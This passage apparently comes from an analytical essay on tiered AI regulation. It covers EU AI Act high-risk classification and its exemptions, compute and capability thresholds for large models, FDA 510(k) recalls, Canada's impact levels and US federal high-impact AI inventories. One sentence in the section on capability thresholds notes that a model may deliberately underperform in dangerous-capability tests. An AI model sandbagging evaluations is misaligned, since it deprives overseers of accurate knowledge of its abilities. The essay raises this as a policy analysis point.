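A system can enter the tier through EU product safety law if that law requires an outside check of the system itself or of a product in which it is a safety component. In July 2026 the EU narrowed this route with a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), excludes software that serves only purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control, but software whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component.

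Software that assigns elevators to calls improves efficiency, so it would normally fall outside the tier, but it would fall inside if a fault could open the doors onto an empty shaft. The law firm Paul, Weiss similarly concludes from the Commission's draft guidelines that calling a component a "performance optimiser" does not exempt it if a realistic failure would create a physical hazard.

The product route therefore depends partly on what could go wrong. The other route depends on what a system is for. It runs through Annex III of the AI Act, which lists uses in eight areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The areas are broad, but only the listed uses count. The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) draw some fine distinctions:

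- Software that scores a person's credit is high-risk. Software that scores a company is not, even if the lender also assesses the owner who backs the loan.
- Software that an accounting firm uses to detect money laundering is not a law enforcement system, because the firm is meeting its own legal duties and not acting for the police.
- Software that ranks applicants for an employer is high-risk. Software that ranks vacancies for a job seeker, who alone sees the results, is not.

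These distinctions don't correspond to the size of the harm. A wrong credit score can ruin a company's owner just as it can ruin someone who borrows in her own name.

Classification on this route depends on the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider makes this assessment before sale, when possibly no one outside the company has seen the system work.

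### The way out

A provider whose system is on the list can still exempt it under Article 6(3) of the Act if the system poses no significant risk. It has to show that the system does at least one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting documents to another format or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the language of a text.
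- It compares finished human decisions with earlier ones to find patterns or deviations, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files, without assessing anyone itself.

A system that profiles people can never use this exit.

The European Commission treats the four conditions as the whole test. A provider that meets any one of them may exempt its system even if some risk remains, but one that meets none cannot do so by proving that its system is unusually safe. On this reading, the exemption depends on the kind of task the system performs, much as the courts' use of intermediate scrutiny depends on the kind of classification a law makes.

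Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, give probability a larger role. They think the provider has to assess the concrete risk, and they treat the four conditions as signs that the risk is low. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, but the Commission has not published a method for calculating it. Gasiola et al. therefore warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever method gives a convenient answer.

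Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects one qualified person in every 1,000 applications. The probability of harm is 0.1% if the provider counts each application separately, but an employer that handles 5,000 applications a year has a more than 99% chance of at least one wrongful rejection in that time. Both figures are correct. A provider could also avoid collecting data on mistakes, report that it has observed none, and estimate the risk as zero by treating the observed frequency as the probability.

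A provider also has to choose how to combine probability with severity. The simplest method is to multiply them, but then a terrible harm can score lower than a mild one. A harm with a severity of 10,000 and a probability of one in 100,000 scores 0.1, while one with a severity of 1 and a probability of one in two scores 0.5. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act puts severity first, because lawmakers listed uses that could do serious harm and probability matters only afterward. If they are right, a provider of hiring software cannot argue that losing a job opportunity is a minor harm, because lawmakers have already decided that it isn't.

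Under the Commission's stricter reading, most of this arithmetic is unnecessary because a low number does not exempt a system. But a provider can still argue about how to describe what its software does.

### A tool that sorts job applications

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and has time for 20 interviews. The table shows how the draft guidelines would treat different kinds of software. Every row except the third closely follows the Commission's examples.

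| What the software does | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Converts CVs to a common format | Exempt | It prepares the files without judging them |
| Checks whether applicants belong to the bar, using an official register | Exempt | It performs a narrow procedural task with a factual answer |
| Corrects the wording of a recruiter's finished notes | Probably exempt | It improves completed human work |
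| Looks for bias in anonymized records of past hiring | Exempt | It finds patterns in completed decisions |
| Organizes CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | Its function is limited and does not materially affect selection |
| Scores applicants and lists the best 20 | High-risk | It evaluates applicants, which is also profiling |

Each exemption has a limit. Software that improves a recruiter's work may point out a contradiction in the notes but may not propose a substantially different shortlist. Software that looks for patterns may compare finished decisions with earlier ones but may not derive criteria from those decisions and reassess the applicants. Software that prepares for a decision may give the recruiter general information, such as the relevant legal rules, but may not recommend a particular applicant.

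The searchable database is the hardest example to classify. The European Commission exempts it as a "narrow procedural" task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks. Meeting one condition is enough, so the error doesn't change the result, though it suggests that the two are hard to tell apart. The order of the search results matters more. A database that lists matching CVs by date only retrieves them, but one that puts the most suitable applicants first is ranking people, which the Commission does not accept as a narrow procedural task.

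The rule on profiling makes the last row of the table easy to decide. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. Software that predicts who would do a job well fits that definition, so its provider cannot use the exit even if it can argue that the software meets one of the four conditions. Software that checks for unusual hiring decisions is also high-risk if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because it is then profiling them.

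Sorting people by sex is not necessarily profiling. The European Commission says that simple classification by age, sex or height may involve no prediction or judgment about the person. In the US, by contrast, a public employer that treats applicants differently by sex faces intermediate scrutiny however simple its rule is. Software that hid women's applications from recruiters would still be high-risk in the EU, but the reason would be that it filtered applicants, not that it used sex.

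A provider also cannot avoid the middle tier by dividing a product into pieces. If one module reads CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third produces a shortlist, the Commission would classify the combination as one system. It would apply the same rule to AI agents that carry out linked steps.

### Review in name only

According to the European Commission, software that ranks job applicants is not exempt from the high-risk tier merely because a recruiter makes the final decision. Involving a person does not change what the software is for, so a provider cannot exempt it just by requiring human involvement. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply within the high-risk tier.

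The Commission still allows the type and degree of human involvement to help show that a task is only procedural or preparatory, or that the software only improves finished human work. This gives providers an incentive to write a human reviewer into their instructions, even if the reviewer will not have time to disagree with the software.

In the example, a recruiter would need about 83 hours to read all 1,000 applications at five minutes each, but less than two hours to read only the 20 that the software recommends. An employer that bought the software to save that time is unlikely to have a recruiter read every application anyway. The recruiter may have full authority to choose someone else but never see the other 980 applications.

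In one European Commission example, software checks job applicants' backgrounds and labels them low, medium or high risk. A person formally reviews the results, but recruiters may set aside "high risk" applicants before anyone opens their files. The Commission classifies the software as high-risk because it heavily influences who advances. It reaches the same conclusion about a ride-hailing platform that sets drivers' pay automatically. The platform nominally has human oversight, but appeals rarely change anything.

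Hiring software is easy to classify when an example states how recruiters use it in practice. A real provider classifies its software before sale, before a customer's recruiters carry out their nominal review. An authority could later compare the recruiters' choices with the software's ranking to see how often they disagreed. But an exemption also frees the customer from the Act's duty to keep logs, so evidence that the review was nominal may not exist.

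A provider's description of its software can keep the software out of the middle tier, much as Tennessee's description of its law as a medical rule helped keep the law out of intermediate scrutiny in *Skrmetti*. The main difference is that a provider's description takes effect without the examination that a court gave Tennessee's before choosing a standard.

### The dispute over registration

Nobody approves an exemption in advance, so the Act gives authorities other ways to learn about it. The provider must write down what the system is for, why it is on the list, which condition for exemption it meets and why it does not profile people, and must register the system in an EU database.

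In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement for exempted systems. The EU's data protection bodies objected, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Parliament and the member states' governments kept the requirement. *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, describes the result as a lighter version of the original duty. The final text reduces the information that providers must submit but calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

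The case for dropping registration was that these systems are supposed to pose little risk. A company that sells interview-scheduling software gains nothing by registering it, and neither do the applicants. But the register is most useful when a provider has wrongly classified its system as exempt. Without it, an authority might learn of the error only from a complaint, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to know that the employer's software was treated as exempt. Employers can also consult the register before they buy.

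If an authority finds a mistake, it can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid them. These powers depend on somebody reading the entries and asking for the reasoning behind them.

The register also has a gap that the dispute did not address. A provider that decides the list does not cover its system does not have to claim an exemption or register anything. Software that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements, for example, falls outside the list because it does not recruit or select anyone. That seems right, but a provider that wrongly decided its product was outside the list would also leave no entry for an authority to find.

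### The draft guidelines

The Commission was supposed to publish its classification guidelines by February 2, 2026, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission published a draft on May 19. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission accepted comments until July 23 and promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version had apparently not appeared by early December.

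Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers have time to adjust, since the rules for listed uses apply from December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2, 2028. Until then, there will be little evidence of how often providers claim the exemption or authorities disagree with them.

### Systems with no single purpose

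A chatbot can rank job applicants, draft contracts or write poems, so it is hard to classify by purpose. The European Commission proposes to treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the chatbot screening CVs.

A provider that excludes hiring in all its materials can keep its chatbot out of the tier. If an employer then turns the chatbot into a hiring tool, the employer may take on the provider's duties, because it has changed the intended purpose. This puts responsibility on the company that chose the risky use, but that company may know little about how the model works. The Digital Omnibus generally requires the original provider to share information and technical access in such cases, unless it has clearly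 specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

The EU also regulates the models that these systems are built on. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act sorts AI systems by risk but general-purpose models by capability. Capability is hard to measure, so regulators start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

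### Tiers set by training compute

The Commission's indicative criteria for a general-purpose model are a training threshold of 10²³ operations and the ability to generate content such as language or images, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown. The Act as passed in 2024 also has a stricter tier for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that could spread widely because of a model's capabilities and reach. It presumes that a model belongs in the stricter tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold.

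A common approximation is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, just above the lower threshold. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations on 16 trillion tokens and 1.02 × 10²⁵ on 17 trillion. Only the second version exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, although the two would probably be almost equally capable.

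The developers of the largest models have less control over their classification than providers of listed systems, such as hiring software, who can grant themselves an exemption. A developer must notify the Commission when its model reaches the higher threshold. It may argue that the model does not pose systemic risks, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also place a model in the stricter tier even if it is below the threshold.

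Compute has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and cannot change it by rewriting the advertising. But it is only a proxy for what a model can do, and it misses several things:

- Better training methods produce the same ability with less compute. If they halve the compute needed every year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations today will take 7.5 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below the threshold.
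- A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, and so pass on some of the larger model's ability cheaply.
- A model may solve harder problems if it spends more computation on each answer after training.
- A specialized model, for instance one for designing proteins, may be dangerous in its field even though its training took relatively little compute.

Compute also doesn't measure how a model is used. A small model that rejects qualified applicants can harm them more than a huge model that writes poems.

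### Tiers set by dangerous capability

The leading AI laboratories have set their own tiers based on what a model can do. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI used two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reached "High", in effect a middle tier, if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI had to have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reached "Critical" if it could create entirely new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then needed safeguards during development too.

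Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger security and safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its higher threshold covered models that could help state weapons programs. Google DeepMind similarly defined "critical capability levels" for several kinds of severe harm.

These thresholds track the danger more closely than compute does. They would cover a small model that could help someone make a weapon, and they would not burden a large model merely for its size. Gasiola and colleagues point out that nobody can measure the probability of an event so rare that it may never have happened, such as someone making a biological weapon with AI. Capability thresholds avoid this problem because they depend on what a model could help a person do, not on how often anyone would try.

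But a capability is harder to establish than a number of operations. Testers may miss an ability that skilled users later bring out with better instructions or additional software. A model may also perform below its ability in a test, even deliberately. Failing to find a dangerous ability is therefore weaker evidence than finding one, and a company that tests less thoroughly is more likely to keep its model in the lower tier.

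The wording of the thresholds also leaves room for disagreement. "Significant" help is no clearer a standard than an "important" purpose is under intermediate scrutiny. Under a voluntary framework, the company decides what "significant" means, runs or commissions the tests, and can later rewrite the threshold.

Capability thresholds also cover only the dangers their authors chose. A hiring tool may rank women below equally qualified men even if its model cannot help anyone make a weapon, and weapons and cyberattack thresholds would not detect that. Annex III covers the hiring tool but does not address how capable its model is.

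## Has a middle tier protected people where it has been tried?

No one can tell yet whether the EU's high-risk tier protects people, because no company has had to meet its duties. The duties for listed uses, such as hiring software, were supposed to start on August 2, 2026. In July the EU moved that date to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028.

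The EU postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards and guidelines for meeting them were not ready. Lawmakers wanted companies to have these first, according to *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, a notice from Denmark's standards body, Danish Standards. The Commission had originally proposed that the duties for listed uses begin six months after it confirmed that standards or guidelines were available, and those for products after twelve months, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Under that proposal, the current dates were the latest the duties could start. Lawmakers made those dates fixed, which lets companies plan but means the duties may start before the standards are finished.

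Results will take longer to appear than the dates suggest. If a system is already on sale when the duties begin, the AI Act generally covers it only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could buy hiring software in November 2027 and use it for years without the tier's duties applying. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

Better evidence comes from medical devices, which the US has sorted into three classes since 1976, and from governments that sort their own AI systems.

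### A test against older devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigns each type of medical device to a class according to how much control it needs. Class I covers simple products such as tongue depressors. Their makers follow general rules on labeling and manufacturing, and can usually start selling without the FDA's permission. Class II, the middle tier, covers products such as infusion pumps and powered wheelchairs, which must also meet special requirements for their type. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could cause serious injury, such as replacement heart valves. Their makers normally need to get premarket approval by giving the FDA evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective.

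Most class II manufacturers that need the FDA's permission only have to show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the statute. The new device must have the same intended use as the older one. If its technology is different, it must raise no new kind of safety question, and data must show that the device is as safe and effective. A device with no older counterpart can enter class II by a separate route, and later devices can then claim equivalence to it.

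Under 510(k), a manufacturer compares its device with an older one rather than with a purpose, as intermediate scrutiny would require, so the result depends heavily on how good the older device was. Manufacturers could use devices sold before 1976 for this comparison, although the FDA had not reviewed most of them. Small differences can also add up. Suppose each new version of a pump fails 10% more often than the one before, a difference too small for the manufacturer's tests to detect. After seven new versions, all of which passed, the failure rate has nearly doubled.

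In 2010 the manufacturer DePuy recalled a metal hip implant because unusually many patients needed a second operation. The FDA had cleared the implant without a clinical trial, based on a claim that it was equivalent to older devices. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg (2013) traced that claim back through dozens of earlier devices.

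In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court considered a suit by Lora Lohr, who needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. Medtronic, the manufacturer, argued that federal regulation of the pacemaker ruled out her suit. Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, noted that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and about 20 hours on a 510(k) clearance. The figures came from a 1987 congressional hearing, so they are a poor guide to the FDA's workload today. The Court let Lohr sue over the pacemaker's design because the FDA had checked only whether the device was equivalent to an older one.

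In 2008 the Court ruled that premarket approval does block most such suits. Patients whose devices had the lighter review therefore have more access to the courts. The EU's AI Act does not offset lighter review in this way, because it gives people no right to sue over systems in any tier.

Lohr's pacemaker and the DePuy hip were class III devices, but Congress had let some older types in that class use the 510(k) route until the FDA required full applications. These two cases are evidence about the 510(k) equivalence test, which most class II devices also face, rather than about class II itself.

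The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to examine the 510(k) route. The institute's report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that 510(k) clearance could not reliably screen moderate-risk devices for safety and effectiveness, because Congress had not designed it to do so. It recommended replacing the route rather than repairing it. It also found that the FDA's information about devices in use was too poor to show whether devices cleared this way were generally dangerous.

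Jeffrey Shuren, who headed the FDA's device center, replied that the agency did not think it should eliminate the route but was open to ideas for improving it. A reasonable argument for keeping it is that a manufacturer that fixes a confusing screen on an infusion pump can get the safer pump to hospitals without running a new trial. If every improvement needed full approval, some manufacturers would leave the old screen in place.

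### What recalls can show

Critics of the 510(k) route often cite recalls. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, by Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen (2011), examined 113 recalls from 2005 through 2009 that the FDA put in its most serious category. The FDA had cleared 80 of the devices (71%) through 510(k) and given 21 (19%) premarket approval.

About 99% of the devices that the FDA lets through one of these two routes use 510(k), so the 71% is less damning than it sounds. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Jonathan Dubin and colleagues (2021) counted the devices as well as the recalls. They followed about 28,200 devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) from 2008 through 2017 and about 310 that it approved.

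| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | About 28,200 | About 310 |
| Recalled for any reason | 11% | 27% |
| Recalled in the most serious category | 0.8% | 5% |

The products with the stricter review therefore had several times as many serious recalls per device. This doesn't mean that stricter review makes devices worse, because the FDA reserves its strictest review for the devices whose faults can do the most harm. A fault in a heart valve can kill, while a similar one in a wheelchair may only strand someone. To measure the effect of the review itself, researchers would have to compare similar devices that went through different routes.

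Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A manufacturer may recall a product before it hurts anybody, and a fault that nobody notices never leads to a recall. An agency that monitors devices more closely will probably find more faults and so have more recalls. The recall figures do not show that the middle class failed or how many injuries it prevented.

### AI-enabled devices

The AI-enabled devices that the FDA has cleared are the closest thing to a real trial of a middle tier for AI. The agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by July 2025, according to TechTarget. Nearly all of the AI devices it has cleared used the 510(k) route, as Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance* reports.

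*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a study in JAMA Health Forum, covered 950 devices that the FDA authorized through November 2024. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of them, or about 6%, were involved in 182 recall events, most often because the device made a diagnostic or measurement error. One problem can produce several recall numbers, so the 182 events are not necessarily separate faults. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

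The 6% is lower than the 11% for 510(k) devices in general, but many AI devices had been on sale for only a short time. This also makes it hard to interpret the study's finding that about 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorization. A device on sale for eighteen months cannot have a recall in its fifth year, so recalls in a young group of products will always seem early.

More usefully, the study found that devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled than those with it. The 510(k) route does not require a manufacturer to test a device prospectively, meaning on new patients and not only on old records. Tinglong Dai, the study's lead author, also said the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials, but that statement has the same problem as the 71%, since most AI devices that were never recalled may have lacked trials too.

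Ren and Caiani (2026) found a similar pattern in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They examined 903 devices and found more recalls among those with no information on supporting clinical studies. They also estimated that devices with use-related problems were recalled at over three times the normal rate, though the plausible range ran from slightly below normal to almost eleven times normal.

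Neither study proves that testing prevented the faults. A company that pays for a clinical study may also write better software, and doctors have more chances to notice an error in a widely used product. According to TechTarget, publicly traded companies made most of the recalled devices, perhaps partly because many hospitals use their products.

Still, the pattern fits a weakness in the 510(k) route. Two AI devices can be in the same class even if only one manufacturer tested its software on new patients, and a hospital can't tell from 510(k) clearance alone whether a device was tested this way. If such testing reduces faults, a middle tier that required it would probably protect patients better than the present one.

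### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government sorts its own automated systems into four levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system goes into use, and to publish the results. The department answers questions such as whom the system affects, how seriously, and whether the effects can be reversed. Each answer is worth points, and the total as a percentage of the maximum determines the system's level.

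| Level | Score | Who may make the decision | Minimum outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system | None |
| II | 26–50% | The system | One expert |
| III | 51–75% | A person must make the final decision | One expert |
| IV | 76–100% | A person must make the final decision | Two experts |

The minimum numbers of experts come from a Government of Canada guide (2025), which recommends consulting more than one expert at every level. Higher levels also bring other duties, including fuller explanations to the people affected.

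Canada's method resembles Justice Marshall's sliding scale, except that the questionnaire gives every answer a fixed number of points, so two officials who give the same answers will reach the same level. They may still disagree about the answers, and a small disagreement matters near a boundary, because a system can decide cases alone with a score of 50% but not with 51%.

The department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire, so it has some influence over the result. The tool also deducts 15% from the impact score if the department earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk. A system at 55% would then fall to about 47%, from level III to level II, and would no longer need a person to make the final decision. After that, the department can change the level only by completing a new assessment, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment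 tool*.

The directive covers even systems that only support an official's decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so a department cannot avoid it by having someone approve the output. But it applies only to systems that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020. Older systems are exempt unless a department changes them significantly, much as older devices were in the US.

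Compliance was poor at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board, which runs the scheme. The newspaper also found that the Department of National Defence had skipped an assessment it should have done. The Treasury Board replied that more assessments would follow.

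Some of the published assessments have since proved useful. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who reads them to learn how Canada's immigration agency uses algorithms in his clients' cases. These algorithms can influence whether a refugee may work or a couple has to live apart. If a lawyer knows that an algorithm flagged a case as risky, he can at least ask for the reason.

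That is a real benefit, but it is not the same as fewer wrong decisions. A department writes its assessment before the system runs, so the document contains predictions about harm and plans for avoiding it. There appears to be no public study of whether level III systems make fewer mistakes than they would have at level II, or of how often departments choose the wrong level.

### The US high-impact category

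The US government has published more about its own middle tier. In April 2025 the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued a memorandum known as M-25-21. Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a use of AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as rights, health, safety, jobs or access to government services. Agencies may use such a system, but only with seven minimum safeguards:

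- They must test it before use.
- They must write an impact assessment, which has to state the expected benefit and include comments from an agency reviewer who did not help develop the system.
- They must monitor it for harm.
- They must train its operators.
- They must provide suitable human oversight.
- They must give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
- They must let users and the public give feedback.

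Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these safeguards or stop using the system. Small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a safeguard after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

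OMB presumes that some uses of AI, including many in hiring, policing and health care, are high-impact. An official can rebut the presumption in writing, and the chief AI officer can overrule that decision. As in the EU, the organization that wants to use or sell the system is the first to judge its tier.

### How many systems are in the tier?

For 2025, 41 agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, including some still in development or already retired. They labeled 445 (12%) high-impact. The table uses figures from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tabulates OMB's data.

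| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All 41 agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

Different missions explain some of this. NASA told FedScoop, a federal technology news site, that most of its AI uses are in research (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Mission explains less about the health department, which reported the most uses of any agency but considered only two high-impact.

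Agencies also disagree about what "high-impact" means. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that two parts of Homeland Security treated similar facts in opposite ways. Immigration and Customs Enforcement left a use out of the tier if the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept uses in even when officers did not rely on the output alone. Two offices in the Justice Department apparently listed the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and only one labeled it high-impact. The government has used PATTERN to help determine who qualifies for early release.

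The Biden administration used a broader test, which covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome. Under that test, agencies flagged 351 uses (16.5%) in 2024. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine Justice Department law enforcement tools. Agencies cited the "principal basis" test in more than half of those 32 cases. Eight uses moved into the high-impact tier.

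Agencies decided that another 110 uses in the 2025 inventory were not high-impact, although they fall into categories that OMB presumes to be. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, but much easier to tell whether it is part of the process.

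Some agencies have arguably read the test too narrowly. The memorandum refers to *a* principal basis, so a decision can have more than one, and it states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. An agency misreads this as *the* principal basis if it exempts a tool simply because an official makes the final decision.

In August 2026, the government's personnel office took a more careful position that also removes some systems from the tier. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the office told agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is usually not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that summaries and recommendations about an applicant will clearly influence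 who gets the job. The European Commission rejected a similar exemption in its draft guidelines.

The personnel office's reasoning is sound if officials actually review the evidence themselves. But a use that leaves the tier because of human review is also exempt from the testing and monitoring that would show whether the review works.

### Did agencies provide the safeguards?

The consolidated inventory contains little evidence that they did. AI Analytics found no answer about testing for 318 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 71%. Agencies reported completed testing for 45 uses and an established appeal process for 16. They said an appeal process did not apply to another 34.

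As AI Analytics warns, a blank entry does not mean that an agency skipped the safeguard. The 445 also include systems not yet in use, and an agency need not finish testing those. Brookings avoided that problem by looking only at deployed high-impact uses, and more than 85% of them still lacked some of the required information.

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, its article on the April deadline. Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, including software that helps review colonoscopies. It also retired four others or returned them to development. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short.

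Other agencies complied only in part or reclassified their systems. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates.

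Agencies made little use of waivers. FedScoop found one in use, at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived the independent review for a document-search tool that it did not classify as high-impact. An agency must justify, publish and renew a waiver each year, so it has little reason to seek one if it can take the system out of the tier by deciding that the output isn't a principal basis for any decision or action. Under the earlier system, agencies relied on extensions instead. The 2024 inventory as first published listed 227 uses affecting rights or safety, according to MeriTalk, and BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* reports that OMB gave 206 uses up to another year to comply.

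Independent auditors have found similar problems. A 2025 audit found that Homeland Security had only limited evidence that its AI uses met federal requirements, according to Biometric Update. The department has since moved more uses out of the high-impact category, and FedScoop reports that Customs and Border Protection gave no justification for reclassifying one of them, an identity app for travelers. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses. In September 2026 its inspector general told it to improve how it classifies its AI uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

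The withdrawal of systems at the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Labor is the best sign that the tier changed what agencies did, not only what they wrote. But the public record does not show whether those systems had been making harmful mistakes, and if they worked well, withdrawing them deprived people of a useful service.

### Two similar tools in different tiers

The clearest test of the federal tier could have come from Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. Its inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) compared two kinds of AI. The VA classified Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the medical notes, as high-impact and applied the safeguards. It left two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, outside the tier.

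Staff nevertheless used the chat tools for much the same work. The auditors reviewed 135 prompts that employees had shared with one another and classified 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. VA officials compared the chat tools to a search engine. The auditors disagreed, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chat tool writes new text that can go into a patient's record.

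Mistakes in that text can be serious. The auditors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of the sentences were invented. Of those inventions, 44% were serious, meaning they could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them. The AI also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of these omissions were serious. The study measured what the AI wrote before correction, so it doesn't show how many patients received the wrong treatment.

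The VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 reports a year. The auditors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. AI could have contributed to reported errors without being mentioned, because the system had no category for AI and the VA had no way to tell which records AI had helped to write. An employee who reported a wrong dose, for example, might not have known that a chat tool had put it in the notes.

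The VA therefore had two similar kinds of tool, one with the safeguards and one without, and could not compare the harm they caused. It agreed to consider safeguards for the chat tools and to track AI-related errors, with a target date of April 2027.

The comparison would not be very hard to make. If a serious error remains in 1% of notes written with a chat tool and 0.5% of those written with the scribe, reviewers who checked about 4,700 notes of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. The VA would first have to label the notes, then assign the tools to clinics at random or at least compare similar patients, because doctors may prefer one tool for routine visits and the other for complicated ones. Even then, the scribe might do better because of its design rather than its safeguards, so the cleanest test would be to give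 all the clinics the same chat tool and introduce the safeguards at half of them first.

The EU has a similar opportunity before December 2027. Authorities or researchers could measure how often hiring software wrongly rejects qualified applicants now, before the high-risk duties apply to its makers, and again afterward.

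## What could a regulator borrow from the court standard, and what not?

A regulator could borrow most of what intermediate scrutiny requires a government to prove, but it should not borrow the standard's trigger or its vague wording. It could require public bodies to show an "important" purpose, but could hardly require this of private companies. The argument for borrowing starts from the theory that constitutional tests are already a kind of risk regulation.

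### Constitutional tests as risk regulation

Environmental and workplace agencies regulate direct risks to life and health. In *Judicial Doctrine as Risk Regulation*, Kent and Denning (2015) argue that when the Supreme Court chooses a test, it regulates the risk that officials will violate the Constitution. On this view, a law is like a product that may be dangerous, the legislature is its manufacturer, and the Court is the safety agency that decides how much proof to require.

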